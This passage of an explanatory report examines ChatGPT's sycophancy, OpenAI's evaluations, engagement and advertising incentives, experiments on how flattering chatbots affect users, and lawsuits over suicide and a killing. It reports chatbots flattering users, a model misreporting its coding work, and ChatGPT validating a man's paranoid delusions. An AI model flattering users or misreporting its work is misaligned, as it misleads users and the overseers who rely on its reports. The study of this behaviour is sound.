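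The improvement is large, and the agreement between the fixed test and real conversations makes it more convincing. But OpenAI did not explain the scale of the offline score or publish how common sycophancy was initially. A 69 percent fall could mean a drop from 10 percent of answers to about 3 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. With hundreds of millions of users, even 0.3 percent would affect a great many conversations.

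In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the short-term improvement but worried that training against a sycophancy score teaches a model to flatter in ways people do not notice, which he considered more dangerous. The card does not specify whether the same grader produced both the training reward and the test result. If it did, the test could miss such flattery too.

Some outside evidence is consistent with OpenAI's figures. In one test, Cheng and colleagues presented models with each conflict from both sides, using conflicts that OpenAI had no part in choosing. GPT-5 cleared both parties of wrongdoing about half as often as an older version of GPT-4o did.

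### Why GPT-4o came back, and why OpenAI retired it

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and users protested immediately. According to the data company Surge AI, some found GPT-4o more personable and human and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. Others told OpenAI they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

The company later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so these users may have missed qualities unrelated to sycophancy, such as its humor or prose. But the protest showed OpenAI that it could lose goodwill by making ChatGPT less validating, and by late November 2025 it was offering a choice of personalities, including "friendly" and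 "candid".

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Its main stated reasons were that newer models now had the improvements in personality, creative help and customization that GPT-4o's supporters had asked for, and that nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2, with only 0.1 percent of users still choosing GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people use. The announcement does not mention sycophancy, safety or lawsuits.

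OpenAI did not give safety as its reason for retiring GPT-4o, but readers of the news coverage could easily conclude that it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) repeated the company's usage figure and mentioned users' attachment to the model's people-pleasing style. In TechCrunch, Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026) discussed the retirement alongside lawsuits over self-harm and delusions, and called GPT-4o the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Safety may have played a part in the decision, and a company with pending lawsuits has good reason not to say so.

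OpenAI did not say whether the 0.1 percent usage figure covered all users or only those who could select GPT-4o, and many could not. If it covered all users, and ChatGPT still had the 800 million weekly users that the Times reported in 2025, as many as 800,000 people might have been choosing the model on a given day.

Some users kept access to GPT-4o after others lost it in February. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it until April 3 inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The January announcement also left it available for the time being to outside developers building products on OpenAI's models.

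### Sycophancy in OpenAI's current models

After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI devoted more of its published testing to emotional distress and dependence. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, and said the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to users in distress by 65 to 80 percent.

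The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, includes results for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but no sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults on August 6, has no entry for sycophancy in its table of contents.

For the emotional-reliance test, OpenAI has a simulated user hold a long, difficult conversation with the chatbot and measures the share of replies that comply with its policies. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for higher-paying subscribers, complied in 96.1 percent of replies, compared with 98.9 percent for the June version of the model it replaced. OpenAI considered the two largely comparable. It found a statistically significant decline on self-harm, from 96.7 to 90.1 percent, but in online experiments it saw no increase in undesirable responses on any of the three subjects.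 Because the company builds these tests from hard cases, the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra, the newest flagship, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. It was also less likely to misrepresent its work in coding tasks, for example by reporting an action it had not completed. The card's health and alignment sections do not include a sycophancy score, though one would fit most naturally there.

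Emotional reliance and sycophancy overlap, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A chatbot that encourages a lonely man to call his friends may still tell him that his plan to invest in a restaurant is brilliant. The results in these 2026 cards therefore cannot show whether the reduction in sycophancy that OpenAI measured in GPT-5 has lasted. OpenAI may still be testing for sycophancy internally before each release, as it promised in 2025.

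Outside tests of the newest models are mostly informal. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter tried five times to get ChatGPT to flatter them, and the results did not support some users' complaints that it was as sycophantic as ever. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that chatbots would eventually endorse an obvious falsehood, such as a flat Earth, if the user pushed back often enough. According to TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), one of the universities said companies had made substantial changes since the study, so its results may not describe the current ChatGPT.

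Stanford researchers who tracked known weaknesses of language models found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse, Gubailovsky reported in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider. The finding covers language models in general, and OpenAI's may have changed differently.

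## How engagement and retention goals can shape ChatGPT

OpenAI judges ChatGPT partly by how many people use it and how often they return. The company uses those figures to help decide which versions to release, which can lead it to choose a flattering version even if ChatGPT's written rules discourage flattery. It can also lead the company to choose a faster or more accurate version, because people return for those qualities too.

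### What OpenAI measures

Companies that run consumer apps usually track some mix of these:

- daily and weekly active users, the number of different people who use the product at least once in a day or a week
- return rate, another name for retention
- session length, how long someone stays in one sitting
- messages per user, over a day or a week

Session length and how often users return can move in opposite directions. If a better answer settles a question in two messages instead of six, the session is shorter, but the user may return more often after finding ChatGPT useful.

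The number of daily users depends on how often people use a product as well as how many people use it. A product with 700 million weekly users averages 100 million a day if each person opens it on one day a week, and 200 million if each opens it on two, so the company can double its daily users without attracting anyone new. The daily average can't fall below a seventh of the weekly figure, because each weekly user opens the product on at least one day. Fortune (2026) estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users in February 2026. That is slightly too low if it still had at least 800 million weekly users, since a seventh of 800 million is about 114 million.

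Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track use by the hour, day, week and month. The decision was controversial at OpenAI, which had cared mainly about impressive research. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

Managers also promoted the daily user count in town-hall meetings and on Slack, and staff could follow it on internal dashboards, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Weekly users grew from 500 million at the end of March 2025 to about 700 million in early August, according to Turley, quoted in Willison (2025). GPT-4o was the default model throughout, but these totals don't show how much of the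 growth came from its agreeable manner and how much from new features or word of mouth.

### How the numbers can affect ChatGPT's answers

Engagement goals can shape ChatGPT most directly through A/B tests, as the choice of the April 2025 update showed. Large tests can detect differences too small for anyone reading the replies to notice. Suppose 70 percent of users return within a week and OpenAI gives each of two versions to 200,000 people. Chance alone would usually change the difference between their return rates by less than 0.3 percentage points, so the test would normally detect a real gain of half a point. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, half a point is 6 million people. If flattery produces some of that gain, picking the winner of each test can make ChatGPT more flattering over many updates without anyone choosing flattery.

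Engagement goals can also shape ChatGPT through training on users' choices. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and in the GPT-4o period it did so millions of times a day. OpenAI used those choices to train the model, a method its staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions that relied heavily on this data showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing such data could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on it in later updates. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as "a 'wow' bump".

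The account in the Journal article that Low reposted is good evidence that a chatbot can become much more popular without becoming much more capable. It does not show that GPT-4o became less accurate, and people may have preferred it partly because its writing was clearer or livelier.

Memory can also give users a reason to stay with ChatGPT. A man planning to open a restaurant may have told it about his savings, his marriage and his brother-in-law's last business, and he would have to repeat all of it to a rival chatbot. Having that history saved is convenient for him and makes him less likely to leave. The same history can also reveal which answer he hopes to hear, and personalization lets ChatGPT mirror his tone.

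A closing question invites another message. "Shall I draft a note asking to see the restaurant's accounts?" is a useful offer if he has not seen them. But if ChatGPT ends every answer with a question, even when the answer is complete, it increases the number of messages without helping him much. Notifications can bring him back after he has closed the app. An alert about a task he set up is useful to him, but a notification sent after a week away to ask how he has been feeling is mostly a way to raise the return rate.

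A human-like persona can make people want to return for company. Over several years, OpenAI's Model Behavior team changed ChatGPT's voice from a cautious robot's to a warm friend's, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write. The company already knew that people could become attached to such a voice. In 2020, its technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and many users fell in love with theirs. OpenAI and Replika later stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

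Users of Replika, a companion app, had gone looking for a relationship, so their experience is only a rough guide to ChatGPT. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT itself daily for a month. ChatGPT's more human-like voice mode made no difference to how they fared, which suggests that sounding human may matter less than what the chatbot says or how much people use it.

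### Subscriptions, advertising and conversation data

OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, advertising, business products and fees from outside developers. A subscriber to ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan in the United States, pays $8 a month however much they chat. Each extra message adds to OpenAI's computing costs but brings in no extra subscription revenue, so the company gains most from subscribers who renew, even if they use ChatGPT only briefly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarized Wall Street Journal reporting that subscriber losses remained a challenge and that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

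Advertising gives OpenAI a stronger reason to want frequent use, because every conversation is another chance to show an ad. Altman defended advertising by arguing that people want to use a lot of AI without paying, as Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI* reported. The company announced its plans for ads in January 2026 and began testing them on February 9 with logged-in American adults on the free and Go plans. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

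OpenAI explained its advertising rules in *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* ("Testing ads in ChatGPT", 2026). The company labels ads, keeps them visually separate from answers and says they do not influence what ChatGPT writes. It does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Its ad policies also single out "personal vulnerability", with examples that include grief and loneliness. If OpenAI enforces these rules well, a long conversation about loneliness earns it no advertising money directly. It could still profit if the habit of talking to ChatGPT brings the user back to ask about a subject where ads are allowed, such as kitchen equipment.

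The ad business has grown quickly. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. With more than a billion weekly users, that is at most about $1 per user a year, compared with $96 from a Go subscriber. Many of those users had never seen an ad, so the average understates what OpenAI can earn from those who do. On October 21, OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100,000 advertisers, with ads available in 89 countries.

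According to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026), OpenAI first planned to put ads below answers, but by October it was also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. Such ads earn more when people send more requests.

The more someone uses ChatGPT, the more material OpenAI has for choosing ads and training models. It chooses ads based on the topic of the current chat, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with. OpenAI promises never to sell conversations to advertisers, who receive only totals such as views and clicks. Users' ratings and choices between answers can also help train the next model.

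OpenAI also faces commercial pressure in the other direction. Rivals have presented themselves as ad-free, and some ran Super Bowl commercials that portrayed advertising as a threat to honest chatbots, as Snyder recounts in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*. ChatGPT would lose much of its value to users if they came to believe that its answers served someone else's interests. In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the ads but did not publish the metrics.

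### What OpenAI says it aims for

OpenAI gave its fullest statement of its goals in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on August 4, 2025. It wrote that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that it did not aim to hold their attention. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," it wrote. OpenAI also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

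That last inference is weak because flattery can also bring people back. OpenAI partly recognized this problem in the same post. It mentioned the over-agreeable update and said it was developing better ways to measure lasting benefit to users, beyond their first reaction to an answer.

The post introduced break reminders, which are pop-ups that suggest a break during long sessions and have buttons for "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI did not define a long session and said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appeared. They may help someone who has lost track of time, but they have little to do with sycophancy, since ChatGPT can endorse a bad investment in a short conversation.

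OpenAI also promised to change how ChatGPT handles serious personal decisions. If a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the arguments instead of giving an answer. This makes it less likely to endorse what the user already wants, but it could still avoid giving clear guidance, which Cheng and colleagues measured as a form of sycophancy.

OpenAI made a firmer promise when it announced advertising. "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," it wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), adding that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) described the pledge on time spent as harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises about ads. The pledge covers only time spent, so OpenAI could keep it and still choose a model because people use it on more days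 each week.

### The push for daily users in late 2025

Two months after the August post, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees with access to the company's Slack as their sources for this. OpenAI had also declared a Code Orange that spring in response to the sycophancy crisis.

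A target for daily users is consistent with OpenAI's public statement in August that it tracked return visits, and the company could have reached it with faster answers or better image tools. Turley's diagnosis is more revealing because he linked the competitive problem to how users perceived a less validating model. When the Times asked about its aims, OpenAI said it wanted "healthy engagement" and repeated that return visits show usefulness.

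Google then overtook OpenAI on LM Arena, and in early December Altman declared a "code red", telling staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and work on ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that the company also postponed its advertising plans, which suggests that it then cared more about ChatGPT's popularity than about quick revenue. In his memo, according to the Journal article reposted by Low, Altman called for more personalization and "better use of user signals", and said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. The Journal reported that these signals included one-click feedback from users, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

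This is the clearest public link between the push for growth and training on approval because the reporters quoted Altman directly, though he did not ask for flattery. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and testing. By then it had also trained GPT-5 to avoid sycophantic answers. Whether those measures were enough depends on how heavily later models relied on user feedback, which the company has not disclosed.

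The Decoder mentions a leaked strategy paper from early January 2025 that described ChatGPT as a "super assistant". This older document adds little, because the description fits a plan to make ChatGPT indispensable, which OpenAI could pursue through either usefulness or attachment.

### What DarkBench measured

A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, or weakens their ability to choose. An example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested for similar behavior in chatbots' replies. It gave 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral 660 prompts designed to provoke that behavior, some written by the researchers and the rest generated by language models. Three of the 14 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) graded all the replies,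 including their own, in six categories.

| Category | What counts | Average of 14 models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewording it | 79% | 52% |
| User retention | Trying to build a friendship with the user | 77% | 84% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% | 80% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person or human-like being | 35% | 33% |
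| Brand bias | Favoring its own maker or products | 29% | 63% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly untruthful to reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% | 16% |

GPT-4o's 84 percent for user retention comes from a test that gave the model one prompt at a time, each deliberately asking for friendship or emotional support. The researchers did not measure whether users came back, and the figure does not show how often the model tries to prolong ordinary conversations. In the published example, the user has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and "could really use a friend right now". A kind answer can easily look like an attempt at friendship, and the category does not separate comfort from manipulation very well.

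The sycophancy score is also narrow, because its prompts test only whether the model agrees with conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. A chatbot could reject all of these claims and still call a poor business plan brilliant, so GPT-4o's score of 16 percent is not evidence that it rarely flattered people.

The grading was also less reliable for sycophancy than for user retention. Kran and colleagues measured agreement between the three graders and human annotators on 1,680 examples, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.72 for user retention and from 0.27 to 0.73 for sycophancy, depending on the grader.

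The models are now old, and the researchers tested them without the private system prompts that companies use in their chatbots. They did not test notifications, though they suggested that nagging could appear in apps that send them. They also concluded that companies had explicitly designed some models to favor their own products. The replies alone are not enough to establish that, because a preference for the maker's brand may come from training data that nobody chose for that purpose. For the same reason, replies alone cannot establish that a company designed a model to act like a friend.

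### Why engagement and sycophancy are different

ChatGPT can keep users without flattering them if it helps with tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet or explaining a lab result. A high return rate is then a sign of quality. Flattery can also drive people away. Fortune attributed GPT-4o's flattery to a likely attempt to optimize for engagement, but noted that users complained that the chatbot had become ridiculous and unhelpful.

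In DarkBench, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o both scored 84 percent for user retention, but Claude 3 Opus was sycophantic on only 1 percent of the relevant prompts. Across all 14 models, the two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.58 (1 would be a perfect correlation). The sample is small and several models come from the same companies, so this is weak evidence on whether one behavior causes the other.

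Sycophancy and engagement are most likely to reinforce each other when users cannot easily judge the answer. A programmer finds out that code is bad when it fails, but someone who asks whether their family has treated them unfairly may never learn that the reply was one-sided, and may come back because it felt good. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that companies want products people enjoy, and that an agreeable chatbot is one way to provide them. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that it acted on that reasoning, and their complaints resemble earlier claims against Meta, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

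### What evidence would show a trade

To show that OpenAI traded accuracy for return visits, an investigator would need to find a version that was less accurate or more sycophantic, show that this brought people back more often, and show that OpenAI knew about the problem when it chose that version. The company's A/B tests are the natural place to start. Suppose, with invented figures, that it had compared three versions:

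| Version | Users who return within a week | Replies that accept a user's false claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 8% |
| B | 70.6% | 12% |
| C: B retrained to correct false claims | 70.1% | 8% |

The choice of B over A would prove little, because B might also be faster or write better. Comparing B with C is more useful because, if retraining changed almost nothing else, most of B's gain came from agreeing with false claims. If OpenAI saw all three results and released B, that would be strong evidence of a trade. If it never measured false claims, the records would suggest carelessness or a decision not to check.

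Staff goals and bonuses matter as well as messages about a launch, because a team whose pay depends on the number of daily users has a reason to discount a vague warning about tone. Records of how OpenAI set the weight of user feedback before and after the December memo would show whether it accepted more sycophancy in return for growth.

Some records could help OpenAI, such as any showing that it rejected popular versions because they flattered people, or kept a correction even though it lost daily users as a result. It released GPT-5 as a less agreeable model and then faced a backlash from users, which is some evidence that it did not always put return visits first. Its decision to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers is harder to interpret without knowing what the company's tests had shown about why subscribers wanted that model.

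## Evidence that sycophantic answers harm users

How OpenAI came to produce flattering answers matters mainly if those answers harm users. Controlled experiments show that they can change what people believe and intend to do after a single chat. Loneliness, delusions and suicide are much worse outcomes, but the evidence that flattering answers cause them is weaker. It comes mostly from usage data and individual cases, which can't show how the same person would have fared with a more candid chatbot.

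### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known experiments appear in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. The three experiments tested 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be the poster's fault, and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, each participant recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly chose who got sycophantic replies, so the differences between the groups cannot be due to some people seeking out flattery.

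The table shows how far the sycophantic group's average differed from the other group's, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

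In the live chats, participants who received sycophantic replies felt about 25 percent more in the right than the others. They were also about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship by apologizing, doing something to improve matters or changing their own behavior. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Half of the group that received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

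People liked the replies that had this effect. After the live chats, they rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted its competence 8 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. A friendlier tone did not change participants' judgments of the dispute. They trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so labeling chatbots as AI may do little good.

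The main weakness is the lack of a neutral comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published the instructions for the live chats in a preprint with the same title. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as the opposite of all three. The gap of 1.03 points could come from the flattery, from the criticism the other group received, or from both. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

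The researchers also chose fairly minor conflicts to spare participants distress, and measured intentions right after the chat. They did not check whether participants later apologized. Dana Calacci, a Pennsylvania State University researcher who was not involved in the study, thought the results might understate the problem. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Calacci noted that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a chatbot.

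### Political opinions and overconfidence

A second set of experiments concerned opinions instead of conduct. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people hold short conversations about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Some talked to a chatbot told to validate their views and others to one that challenged them. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes a control group that chatted about cats and dogs, which makes it possible to separate the effect of flattery from that of being challenged.

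*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. A challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves more favorably on traits such as intelligence and empathy, and considered the chatbot unbiased.

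These shifts were modest and followed a single conversation with a chatbot that the researchers had told to flatter. Without such instructions, GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. This matters for a case against OpenAI because its customers used ChatGPT as the company supplied it.

The third experiment tested validation and one-sided facts separately. One-sided facts caused most of the shift toward more extreme views, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If that holds outside politics, a company could remove the compliments from its chatbot's answers and still leave users with a distorted picture, because the answers would still list mainly facts that favor the users' views.

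### Trials with neutral chatbots or no chatbot

Newer trials fill some of these gaps. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The researchers assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 sessions with it about personal matters that involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

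At the end, the sycophantic group rated its satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one picked from the neutral group about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The sycophantic group also came 0.37 points closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice.

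The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, felt about as understood by them, and showed no less intellectual humility and no difference in emotional well-being. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less, compared with a neutral conversation. The measures differ from those in the Science experiments, but the result strengthens the suspicion that the disapproving chatbot caused part of the effect there.

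The most direct challenge to the case for harm is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest a portfolio or how much money to share. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

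The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. It still brought people with opposing leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate on questions with a correct solution. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought people less close together, but did not push them further apart than if they had decided alone. The economists had surveyed 249 researchers beforehand, and 82 percent predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

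Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something useful even from slanted advice and, on average, discount the flattery. A man considering a restaurant investment might be told that his instincts are excellent and still learn from the same answer that many restaurants fail. But their tasks suit a chatbot because it can supply facts the user lacks. In a family quarrel, a chatbot usually has only the user's side of the story and can add little beyond a reminder that there is another side.

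The benefit does not extend to every task with a right answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An unmodified GPT model hindered discovery of the rule and inflated people's confidence about as much as a model set up to confirm their guesses.

The trial results also conflict on how much flattery people want. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Participants in the economists' experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are compatible if people like more validation than a strictly neutral chatbot offers but mostly don't want more than they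 already get. A company would then have a commercial reason to keep some flattery but avoid the excesses of April 2025.

### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in March and April 2025, and news reports often confuse them with each other. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

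Those assignments made very little difference. After adjusting for time spent, voice users ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a 4-point scale, but this advantage disappeared with longer daily use. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. These figures don't cleanly measure the effect of the assignments, because people spent more time with the voice versions, and adjusting for time spent can distort the comparison when the assignment itself affects it.

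The result that drew most attention was that people who chatted longer each day finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, from about 1 minute a day to nearly 28, so long chats may have made them lonelier, or growing lonelier during the month may have led them to chat more. The trial also cannot show that sycophancy caused these outcomes, because it had no group without a chatbot and Fang and colleagues did not vary how sycophantic ChatGPT was.

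The other study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary users. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find signs of loneliness, dependence, affection and similar states, without people reading the chats. They also compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users, and received 4,076 replies to a survey.

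Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Heavy users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Only OpenAI could have done this analysis, since it holds the conversations, and its employees led the work. The analysis describes who has emotional conversations with ChatGPT but cannot show how those conversations affected them. The averages could also hide serious problems among the heaviest users.

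Other month-long studies suggest brief comfort but no lasting benefit. Kirk and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that a relationship-seeking chatbot improved users' mood temporarily but not their long-term well-being. In a 21-day trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either talked to an AI companion daily or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

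### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The estimates were 0.15 percent for emotional attachment, 0.15 percent for suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent for possible psychosis or mania. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the figure for emotional attachment. The table applies these percentages to ChatGPT's weekly users at that time and a year later, assuming for illustration that the rates stayed the same.

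| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, of 800 million | People, of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows together could count some people more than once. Small detection errors could also distort the figures. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce 800,000 false cases among 800 million people, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. It could also miss people who hide their distress.

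Even perfectly accurate figures on how common distress is among ChatGPT's users would not show how much of it ChatGPT caused. People had suicidal thoughts and psychosis before chatbots existed, and some now write to chatbots about them. The count for that week could be the same whether ChatGPT talked half of the 1.2 million users out of their plans or made half of them worse. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT, by contrast, could not exist without the product, but it is not always harmful.

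On these figures, if a sycophantic model mishandled 1 percent of the users with signs of suicidal planning, it would affect 12,000 people in a week. OpenAI could not reasonably treat such conversations as isolated incidents.

### The Raine case and the Connecticut killing

The lawsuits describe the most serious harms. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company in San Francisco that August. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, then confided in it for months. The New York Times reported that the chatbot repeatedly urged him to tell someone or contact a crisis line, but that he got around some safeguards by saying he was writing a story. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT discouraged this and offered itself as the place where someone would truly see him.

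His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his despair, drew him away from his family and gave him practical information about suicide. In October 2025 they added a claim that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards on self-harm to increase engagement. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms, and that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, which had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also objected that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

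Adam Raine died about two weeks before the widely criticized GPT-4o update reached the public, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His family's case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. The case is also only partly about sycophancy, since a chatbot can give dangerous information without flattering anyone. The reported exchange about his family is the closest to sycophancy, because ChatGPT offered him understanding when he needed someone to intervene.

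The Connecticut case fits the definition of sycophancy more closely. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich. He had posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT online. The Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbot in these videos assured him he was not crazy and supported his belief that people, including his mother, were plotting against him.

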